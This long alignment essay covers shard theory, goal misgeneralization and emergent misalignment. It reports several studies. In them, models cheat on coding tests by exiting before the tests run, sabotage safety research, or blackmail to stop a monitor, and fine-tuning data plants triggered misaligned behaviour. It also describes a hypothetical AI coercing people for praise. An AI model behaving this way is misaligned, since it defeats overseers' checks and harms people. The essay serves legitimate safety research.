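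He begins with a person who falls in love with the moon after hearing their greatest hero call it wonderful. In his simplified picture, valence spreads through the parts of a thought. The moon is part of the thought of a moon poster, so the poster becomes attractive, as do moon trading cards and a trip to the moon with NASA. A villain's plan to blow up the moon becomes horrible. People give valence to concepts like the moon all the time, and it changes what they do, even though there is no sensible answer to whether the moon is good.

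In an AI, developers would raise the valence of "human flourishing" very high and perhaps set everything else to zero. The AI might then neglect to recharge its batteries, so developers would let useful steps regain some valence from the goal they serve. Byrnes sees a danger in this, because the AI might one day reflect on its life and decide that it prefers the steps to the goal.

He chose flourishing partly because it is easy to recognise in many ordinary scenes. He also considered coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but he had no idea what that would look like in practice, and the closest things in his own mind were philosophical blog posts. He rejected a commenter's suggestion, the total well-being of all conscious creatures, because it takes several steps to work out and he needed something the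 AI would hold as a single concept.

"I am being helpful and correctable" is a difficult target for a different reason: to find the concept inside the AI, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere. Human flourishing is about other people, so that concept can become active while the AI watches them. Byrnes suggests playing the AI YouTube videos and noting which of its neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing".

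Those neurons might instead stand for a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. An AI that valued that concept most would presumably want people to say the words. Byrnes grants that this could happen and proposes studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to before changing the concept's valence. The AI also has to understand that the world is real and the videos aren't, which might take some training in a robot body.

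Ruth's trainer faced the same difficulty in separating "says" from "wants", and the same remedy would help. Developers could show the AI a silent film of a contented village, then a film of a politician praising human flourishing over pictures of a famine, and keep only the neurons that respond to the village and not to the politician. This test doesn't change the AI, so developers can discard a bad candidate and try again, whereas a mistaken reward in training has already had its effect. But they still have to choose the films, and any mistake that runs through all of them would end up in the AI's values.

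The method suits Ruth's wants less well because "what Ruth wants" combines a person with a relation. If valence spreads through the parts of a thought, some would presumably go to Ruth herself, and the robot might end up admiring her, much as the moon-lover ends up with a drawer full of trading cards.

Timing is awkward here too, because the AI has to understand flourishing before the developers act, and they have to act before it can resist. Byrnes hoped only for a future much better than the present, and he didn't claim that the plan would achieve even that. By the end of 2025 he liked the plan less. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his year's work, he wrote that the plan had severe problems, which might have no solution. He thought it fitted badly with an AI that keeps learning and meeting new situations, and it unnerved him that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any creature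 that has ever lived. His main alternative, giving an AI something like human social instincts, also had severe problems, and he had no better idea.

He had explained part of his change of mind in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. "Flourishing" is largely another word for "good". People therefore judge whether a strange new way of living counts as flourishing by whether it feels good or bad to them, and the concept seems to them to handle new cases very well. An AI without those feelings would have only the pattern that its developers had found in it.

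## Experiments on which concept training attaches to

Ruth's salt jar and her niece's seed cake are imaginary, and the model of the update has only a few weights. Researchers have also trained real networks on rewards or examples that fit several goals equally well, then changed the situation to see which goal each network had learned. The earliest of these experiments used physical targets in video games.

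### Coins and cheese

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

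An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the gap may reflect only skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better if 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins wherever they were. Levels with the coin moved act like Turner's contrast cases. A few can be enough because, as in the small model, an agent keeps learning from its mistakes after ordinary successes have almost stopped changing it.

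In CoinRun, a few unusual levels can determine which goal the agent learns, because ordinary levels favour neither goal and the game always tracks where the coin is. Ruth's trainer can't count on a few unusual cases being enough, because a trainer who relies on what Ruth says keeps rewarding the wrong goal.

When the rewards favour neither of two goals, something in the network determines which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its rewards. Soares had worried about this kind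 of problem in the diamond story, where rewards also strengthen whatever helps to earn them.

Turner later helped analyze one of the maze networks that Langosco's group had trained with cheese always in the top right corner region. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and recorded whether the network went to the cheese or to the old corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. The network therefore had two goals, and what it could see nearby affected which one it followed. This is quite close to what Pope and Turner mean by shards.

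The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one point in the network tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of these channels often sent the network to a spot with no cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better, though, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking parts that they hadn't found. Byrnes's plan to pick out "human flourishing" by hand would face the same difficulty in a vastly larger network, and nobody could check the result by moving the concept, as the researchers did with the cheese.

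### Insecure code and the character behind it

The game-playing agents knew only what their game had taught them, but a language model has already learned a great deal about people before anyone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a chosen set of examples). In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they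 had fixed in advance.

Betley's group also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These models behaved well on the standard questions, so the code alone can't have caused the misbehavior. The group's explanation is that secretly giving someone flawed code suggests malice, while supplying it for a class does not.

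If that is right, the training attached to an idea about intentions, which requires a model of a mind, rather than to a pattern in the code. Such concepts, then, aren't always harder for training to find, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a robot towards something human-directed. But the idea concerned the assistant's own character, whereas Ruth's trainer wants the robot's actions to depend on what is in Ruth's mind. A good character would have to lead there indirectly, because caring about what Ruth wants is part of being a good helper.

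The persona-subspace paper looked for this character inside the network and found a small set of directions in the network's activity that were present before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing activity along these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can strengthen a concept the network already has, which Turner's story depends on, although the training here used supplied examples instead of rewards.

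The researchers also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. We would expect this if character is what the examples have in common, and it suggests that Ruth's trainer should vary the settings as well as the kinds of conflict.

It is hard to train a model to write bad code without also making it behave badly elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, hoping to confine the bad behavior to it. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that behaved better elsewhere while fitting the training examples about equally well. They could also predict how well a model would behave on a given question after training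 from its internal activity on that question before training.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned the whole network, bad behaviour outside the training subject rose in step with bad behaviour inside it, along nearly the same line for different models. When they changed only the last three layers, the model could learn the behaviour without it spreading to other subjects. So ordinary fine-tuning seems to teach the broad lesson even when the model could learn a narrow one.

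How widely a lesson spreads also depends on the role in which a model learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to exploit flaws in how their work was scored while an instruction gave them a role, such as a playful mentor. Its measure of how far the behaviour stayed within that role was 18.5 points. Training the model beforehand to write in the mentor role just as it normally would lowered the measure to about zero, meaning that the behaviour spread freely outside the role. A robot taught kindness while playing a nurse might therefore be kind mainly in that role.

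Some researchers doubt how solid these findings are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but the cure depended largely on the lengths of the answers. With the lengths evened out, models could be pushed into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which scoring the same answers with another judge or threshold substantially changed the measured misalignment rate, and it describes the reason for the broad spread as an open question. Emergent misalignment has appeared in many models and is probably real, but a difference of a few percentage points between two studies means little.

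### Good behaviour with a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests and still have learned a bad character that appears in certain situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

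Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a stronger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the model was instructed to format its answers like code. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 good examples reduced the rate under that instruction to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

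These results fit the shard picture better than the idea that training gives a model one character, good or bad. The bad influence was present throughout, and cues from the training data activated it. Ruth's trainer would have to watch for unintended cues. If the robot's carelessly labelled lessons all took place in the kitchen, it might be inconsiderate there but considerate elsewhere.

### The same cheating under two prompts

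Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on answers the models hadn't written themselves. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setup closer to Turner's plan, in which models earned rewards for solving coding tasks and some learned to cheat. The cheating models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call such an instruction an inoculation prompt.

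Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected 103 coding problems and made the tests wrong. The model could still pass by cheating, for example by ending its program before any test ran, and the prompt contained hints on how to do so. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then put the models in situations where they could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more than models that never cheated, while those that had learned with permission scored about the same.

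The update rule for the diamond robot may explain this result, because it changes only the weights of features that are present. Suppose a network has one feature for "gets past the tests" and another for "goes behind the developers' backs". Cheating without permission involves both features, so a reward strengthens both, while cheating with permission involves only the first, so a reward leaves the second unchanged. Nobody has shown that large networks work this neatly, but the result is hard to explain if rewards strengthen only the outward act.

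This is relevant to the radio that Ruth's late husband used to turn on. If the robot turns on the radio after Ruth has said "I'm fine", rewarding it could strengthen its concern for her comfort or its readiness to overrule her. If she has told it beforehand that it may try small kindnesses without asking, rewarding the same act should be less likely to teach it to overrule her.

The form of the permission matters, however. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was allowed, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating and kept that view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers think the documents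 could not break the link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from ordinary text. Documents could create a new link, though. A model that had read that cheats judge moral questions by consequences did so more often after it learned to cheat.

A robot might therefore explain very well why Ruth's wants matter and still learn the wrong thing from its next hundred rewards, and asking it about its values would not reveal this.

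Inoculation also has limits. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can become a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the model later received the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to it.

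### Training towards good traits

Good behaviour might spread widely from a little training, as bad behaviour can. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of this. The researchers wrote conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and business, meant to call for 15 traits, among them honesty, fairness, caution and respect for people's ability to run their own lives. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement training with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training without them.

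On 53 tests that others had built independently, the first model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and losses on three. In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that nobody could solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, however, it rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that chance could easily explain.

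The paper concludes that this kind of training could make models "more robustly aligned with human flourishing". The training did reward concern for people's welfare, and the models also improved in areas it hadn't covered. But it strengthened fifteen traits that the researchers had chosen, and a model can be honest and cautious without any settled view of what makes a life go well. The evidence that a single good character underlies the traits is also modest. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, with an average of 0.107, though that is more than chance would give.

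Compassion has spread in a similar way. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented documents in which concern for animals went along with good results. The documents never mentioned people, but the model scored higher on a test of compassion towards people than one trained on documents about city planning. The training apparently strengthened something broader than concern for animals.

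On questions about animals, training on documents also scored higher than training on questions and answers, 77% to 40%, but the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After further training on 5,000 ordinary, unrelated samples, both methods scored about 52%. The gain in compassion towards people remained after the later training that was tested. These results come from one small model, and the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions.

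In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on examples that followed a written set of ethical principles made a model safer in categories that the researchers had left out. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that training on documents about such principles made models better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers out of them, although the training contained no harmful requests. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorted 266 values by how a model represents them. This sorting matched how training on one value changed others better than existing lists of values did. A trainer could use a similar sorting to find out which values would change along with "flourishing" before rewarding it.

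*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on roughly 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The copies differed clearly on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The differences mostly faded in realistic conversations, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did equally well on average. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. Perhaps either set of documents makes the topic more prominent for the model, and later training determines how that affects its behavior.

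None of these methods trains a model on one particular person's wants. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) comes closer than most. Each training prompt came with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool, so the model had to learn to apply whichever set it received rather than memorise one. The paper reports that this carries over to principles the model has never seen. A robot trained with a different person every day might likewise learn to serve whoever is in front of it. But the model was given its principles in writing, and a robot would have to work out most of a person's wants for itself.

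### Keeping to what the user allowed

When people give an agent a task, they leave most of the limits on what it may do unstated. If Ruth asks the robot to deal with a wasps' nest, she expects it not to spray the neighbour's garden. Checking whether a system stays within such limits is a practical way to test whether it acts on what someone wants or only on the task as given.

A related trait is corrigibility, or openness to being redirected or stopped by people. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that recent models were still relatively weak on it, despite steady progress overall. Ruth needs more than corrigibility, because a robot that would stop when she objects could still spray the garden before she notices.

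A model that oversteps may have misjudged what its user would permit, or it may have judged correctly but been influenced more by finishing the task. Developers could tell these apart by asking the model, before it starts, which steps the user would object to, and comparing its answer with what it does. If it says the user would object to spraying the neighbour's garden and then sprays it anyway, more knowledge of people won't help. The CoinRun agents failed in roughly the second way, since they kept all their skill but used it for something else.

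### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains the same network towards a physical target and a human-directed one under equal conditions. The nearest is *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which tests whether training on the reason for a behaviour makes it spread better than training on examples alone. The behaviours include putting the final answer in a box and showing concern for animal welfare. However, the main boxing comparison used a different base model from the animal welfare one, and boxing an answer is a formatting rule, not a physical object.

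Comparing CoinRun with the language models wouldn't be fair either, because only the language models had been trained on text about people. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this difference is decisive. A language model that has learned to predict text also writes what it predicts, so it acquires human-like behaviour along with its knowledge, and later training mostly selects among patterns it already has. An agent whose behaviour comes from rewards learns about people without becoming like them.

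If Byrnes is right, the emergent misalignment results show which existing character a little training brings out, but they are weak evidence about which concept an agent without such characters would come to value. Turner's robot is an intermediate case, because it imitates people before it receives any rewards.

A fair experiment could put copies of one pretrained model in a simulated house, where each copy chooses a parcel and takes it to a simulated resident. Only the reward rule would differ between copies.

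| The parcel must contain | Proxy | Evidence about the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond that the robot can see | A label reading "diamond" | The look of the stone |
| A diamond in a sealed box | A label reading "diamond" | Weight, sound, who packed it |
| What the resident wants | What the resident asks for | Habits, mood, mistaken beliefs |

A program would decide what the resident wants, so the rewards could be as exact as they are for diamonds. Before training, researchers would check how well the network can identify each target when the proxy is misleading, and adjust the evidence until all three targets are equally easy to identify. The proxies would also have to be right equally often. The researchers would then vary the share of training scenes in which proxy and target conflict, starting with 0% and 2%, and count how often each copy follows the target in new rooms with new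 residents. They would need to repeat every run several times because Jose and Stastny's supposedly identical runs differed so much.

A want differs from a visible diamond in being hidden and in belonging to a mind, and the sealed box helps separate the effects of these two differences. If the copy trained on wants did worse than the one with visible diamonds but about as well as the one with sealed boxes, the difficulty would be in inferring hidden things generally. If it also did worse than the sealed-box copy, the difficulty would have something to do with people. If it did better than both, Byrnes would suspect that the model's reading had helped, and the researchers could repeat the experiment with a network that had learned only from the simulated house.

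A second round of experiments could use a trainer who sometimes bases rewards on the label or the request. This would reintroduce the mistakes that CoinRun leaves out, first at equal rates and then at the rates at which real trainers make them. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* asks whether training should direct an AI's concern towards individuals or groups, and which ones. Experiments in the simulated house could partly answer this. One copy of the AI could train with a single resident and another with a hundred. Testing each copy with a stranger would then show whether it had learned to serve a particular person or whoever was there.

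Flourishing would need a different test, because the program would have to contain a definition of it. Researchers could reward a copy only on days when the pleasure, desire and list accounts of well-being agree, then test it on a case where they disagree, such as Ruth's letters from her imaginary friend. This case would have no correct answer, as with the yellow gem and the red line, but the copy's choice would show which account the training had attached to.

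## What becomes of a trained value when its concept changes

An experiment like the one in the simulated house would show what a network valued at the end of its training. A robot that then worked for Ruth for ten years would keep learning about people, and its concept of what she wants would change many times. Its trainers would like its value to follow only the changes that improve the concept.

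### Refined, divided or lost

In the 1790s, chemists burned diamonds and showed that they consist of carbon. The concept became more exact but still picked out nearly all the same stones. By contrast, in 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour found that the name "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in composition and structure. And people who stop believing in their ancestors' ghosts conclude that the word "ghost" refers to nothing.

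In each case, a value attached to the old concept could do any of four things.

| What the value does | Diamond is carbon | Jade is two minerals | There are no ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the successor that best fits past cases | Carbon in diamond's crystal form | Whichever mineral the past stones were | The family's memory of its dead |
| Spreads over several successors | Some value for graphite and charcoal too | Both minerals | Memory, ritual, and the rules the ghosts enforced |
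| Stays with the old detector | Whatever looks like diamond | Whatever looks like jade, including dyed quartz | Creaking stairs and other old signs |
| Lapses | Diamonds become ordinary stones | Both minerals become ordinary stones | Nobody lights incense |

If an agent is trained to value diamond, the value should clearly follow the crystal. An agent that stuck to its old detector would usually be right too, but it would mistake moissanite for diamond. Moissanite is a compound of silicon and carbon that sparkles much like diamond and conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many jewellers' testers.

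The concept of jade that best fits an agent's rewards depends on the stones it has encountered. Chinese carvers worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite from Burma became common in China in the eighteenth century. A robot that learned to value jade in a museum of ancient Chinese carvings would have seen only nephrite, so its rewards would fit "nephrite" and "nephrite or jadeite" equally well. Its past would not determine whether it should care about a jadeite bangle. A trainer could settle this with a contrast case, but only if they already knew there were two minerals.

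Demski imagines people who want to please ghosts and who also base their reasons not to lie or kill on them. If these people stop believing in ghosts, it seems right for their wish to please them to lapse, but their reasons not to lie or kill should survive.

The robot's concept of what a person wants could change in any of these ways. The robot may refine it while learning to read Ruth's hints, and the concept may divide, since people can want things without liking them. But moving the value to the concept that best fits past cases is only as reliable as those cases. If the trainer judged the robot by what Ruth said, the value would move to "what she asks for" once the robot could tell that apart from what she wants.

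### De Blanc's procedure

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives a method for calculating how an agent's goal carries over from an old model of the world to a new one. Each model consists of a list of possible states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. The agent's utility function scores only the states of the old model.

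De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The score of a new state *n* is then

U_new(n) = sum over old states o of φ(o | n) · U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. He translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. With good maps, the result is close to the new model's direct prediction. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities substitutes for another. He adds up the mismatches for all actions in both directions, along with the mismatches in what the agent would sense. A program then adjusts both maps in small steps until the total stops falling. The method doesn't use the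 names of the states, so the agent can't go wrong just because both models use the word "jade".

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The middle columns below give the rounded map from the best of ten runs and the resulting scores. The last column applies the same map to another goal, standing in the second square from the left.

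| New square | Old square it matches | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc concedes that one could argue for stopping one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought, but he finds this far-fetched. With the other goal, some of the value spreads to the middle square, which is now worth half as much as the second, although nobody ever said what it should be worth. If we translate the middle square into the old model and back, we get the same square only 28% of the time, because the old model had no square quite like it.

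By the same arithmetic, a jadeite bangle and a nephrite bangle both inherit the full score of the old "jade bangle", because both match it. That suits a collector who likes the look of jade, but not one who wants the stone the ancient carvers used.

For the ghosts, suppose the old model has two states, a contented ghost and an angry one, which look the same to the agent. Lighting incense always leads to the contented ghost, and doing nothing always leads to the angry one. The new model has a single state with no ghost. The best map matches this state half with the contented ghost and half with the angry one. If a contented ghost was worth 1 and an angry one 0, the new state is worth one half whatever the agent does. The old value therefore no longer gives the agent a reason to light incense, which seems correct.

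The result changes if the old model also said that angry ghosts make the stairs creak. The map then tends to match quiet nights with the contented ghost, and the agent can raise its score by oiling the stairs. De Blanc's procedure matches states by what they look like and what they lead to, without any information about why people cared about the ghosts, so it can transfer a value to something that only shares the same outward signs. For Ruth's robot, it could likewise match "Ruth has what she wants" with "Ruth has stopped complaining."

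De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped others would improve on it. The method isn't practical for large models, and it can produce different maps from different starting points. It also requires both models to be written out as lists of states, which nobody can do for a trained network. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, because designers who want to serve human values may need to know this.

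### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants, co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that gives this task a more general name. It defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. This is meant to deal with model splintering, which happens when the concepts in a model shift or stop working. Any goal that relied on those concepts splinters too. The primer argues that AI alignment needs a solution to this splintering.

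A concept can splinter because the AI's model changes or because the AI meets something new in the world. Chartable's listing for the podcast interview *Concept extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* has an example of each. An AI that learns special relativity has to change its concept of mass, although the world is the same as before. A new combination of sausage and bread makes it unclear what counts as a hot dog, although the AI's model is the same as before. Stopping the robot from learning would therefore prevent only the first kind of splintering. If somebody invented a device that could talk to Ruth in her late husband's voice, the robot would have to decide whether she wanted one, even if its concept of her wants had not changed since its training.

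Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* illustrate strong but underdefined preferences with a Croatian who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Within a few years, Yugoslavia and its communist government were gone. The man could transfer his loyalty to Croatia, to socialism, to his memories or to nothing. He may have felt strongly about all of it, but he never had to choose while Yugoslavia lasted, so he had never settled which part mattered most. Many of Ruth's wants are probably unsettled in the same way.

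Armstrong's definition covers much stranger cases. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an introduction to his writing on the subject, mentions having to define human beings in terms of quantum fields. It claims that people have some skill at extrapolating concepts and that an aligned AI would need more.

According to one argument about a closely related problem, we shouldn't expect a fully automatic method. Suppose a method takes a set of labelled cases and can always label at least one more correctly, without any help. Repeating this with each new case added to the set would eventually label every case, however strange. A few hundred examples of what Ruth wants would then determine everything she could ever want, including things she has not made up her mind about. So either the method contained a complete understanding of human values to begin with, or it can't exist. The argument doesn't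 rule out a method that extends a concept some of the way and then asks someone. Ruth's robot could do that, though she might not know what to answer about the imitation of her husband's voice.

### When the old concept falls silent

A trained network has no map like φ. Its values are connections from features to decisions, and new learning can affect them in two ways. The network may revise the old feature in place, so that the "diamond" feature gradually starts responding to carbon crystals and the value stays connected to it. Or it may form a new feature beside the old one and use the old one less and less.

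The small model of the diamond robot shows the effect of the second possibility. Suppose after ten batches of training the robot starts to represent diamonds with a new feature, "carbon crystal", which has no weight yet, and its "diamond" feature stops responding. The weights on "gem", "shiny" and "object" remain, so the robot treats a diamond exactly like a sapphire and approaches it 25% of the time instead of 94%.

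If the rewards and contrast cases continue, the agent is approaching diamonds 95% of the time again after two more batches. But it also approaches sapphires 82% of the time, because the rewards strengthen "gem" along with the new feature. It takes about 14 batches for the sapphire rate to fall back to 25%. If the rewards have stopped, the value never recovers.

Real networks may well keep their old features for a long time, just as people kept the word "jade". But an agent can also keep a concept without using it in its plans. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, gives the example of the moon, which seems to follow him when he walks at night. He could plan moon flights at NASA and still see the moon follow him home. The illusion would do no harm because his calculations wouldn't use it.

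Byrnes argues that something similar could happen to the concepts people use for one another. When we watch a man reach for his coffee, we can't predict each movement, but we can predict that he will end up drinking it, and we say that he wants it. According to Byrnes, we also picture the wanting as starting in him, with no cause behind it. The better our model of him, the more causes it would include, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases, and the less this picture would fit. An AI might keep the everyday concept but plan with the better model, and a value attached to the everyday concept would then have little effect on what it did. Byrnes worries mainly about the concept of manipulation, but on his account wanting belongs to the same mistaken picture.

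His post also discusses an idea of Demski's that would save part of the picture. Demski suggests that seeing something as an agent may mean being able to predict its results better than its actions. The concept would then depend on the observer's limits, but it could still be useful, as temperature is to anyone who can't follow every molecule. On this view, people's wants would be more like diamond than like ghosts, and for simple wants that seems right. Ruth would still prefer tea after a neuroscientist had explained why. It is less clear what would happen to the distinction between wants that are truly her own and wants that come from outside, since that distinction seems to depend most on the uncaused will.

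### Desires that keep updating and desires that stop

The robot in the small model recovered only because its rewards continued. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes's post from 2025, argues that continued rewards create a serious problem of their own. In the kind of AI he has in mind, learning keeps moving the AI's desires closer to whatever the reward function actually rewards, mistakes included. If a person's feedback is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable AI could get more reward by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise. Byrnes thinks that every reward function anyone has proposed for human well-being has gaps of this kind, and that more updating makes an AI more likely to exploit them. A mild form of this problem affected the robot that lost its head start towards Ruth's wants because its trainer went by her words.

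Developers could therefore stop updating the AI's desires while it goes on learning about the world. Byrnes's plan to set the valence of "human flourishing" by hand is an extreme version of this. But a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the AI learns, and he describes the result as a motivation system built on shifting sand. Eventually the AI will think of an action that fits some of the associations very well and others badly. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, and he expects stranger cases as technology changes.

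A person in this position would think it over and see how they felt about it. Byrnes isn't sure what an AI would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start with no valence, and so become indifferent to the matter. The diamond robot became indifferent in this way when its old feature stopped activating.

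Byrnes's point that people judge "flourishing" by their own reactions, which an AI may lack, also applies to "helpfulness", "human values" and "following my instructions". He compares such words to the joke "I am firm, you are obstinate", in which the choice of word depends on the speaker's attitude. What Ruth wants is a better target in this respect, because it depends on her own reactions, and the robot can ask her about them. Her answers may still be distorted by politeness or forgetting, as mentioned earlier, but she can keep giving new ones.

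The commenter who thought that Byrnes underrated culture suggested that today's models may already have learned an equivalent of people's reactions. The commenter added that people can also reason their way to a moral view and come to feel it later, as with utilitarian concern for strangers, which very few people before the eighteenth century would have understood. The commenter also doubted that people are good at extending their values to truly new situations, arguing that by the standards of Byrnes's ancient Egyptian, the present day does badly because hardly anyone worships Ra.

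Byrnes answered that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expects imitation to matter less in later systems and rewards to matter more. But he said he might have been thinking about the point slightly wrong. The evidence supports the commenter for ordinary cases, where models judge much as people do. Neither side has much evidence about cases unlike anything in human writing.

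Another commenter pointed out that the terms "under-sculpting" and "over-sculpting" suggest a happy medium, but an AI can have both problems at once. Byrnes hopes it will help to allow some updates to desires but not others. He doubts the other obvious remedy, which is to find a concept so exact that nothing the AI learns could blur it. He knows of no concept that is exact in every future the AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting people against other AIs. Diamond might be exact enough, but it fails the other two conditions.

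### Turner's reasons for expecting stability

Turner expected continued rewards, and later the agent's own efforts, to keep his robot valuing diamonds as it learned more.

Byrnes's account is a reason not to rely on the rewards, because the same rewards that hold the concept in place would also teach the agent any mistakes they contain. How much this matters depends on the target. Turner can keep rewarding his robot for a long time with little risk, because trainers rarely mislabel diamonds. They misjudge what Ruth wants more often and more systematically. Her robot's value needs continued rewards at least as much as the diamond robot's does, but those rewards are more likely to corrupt it.

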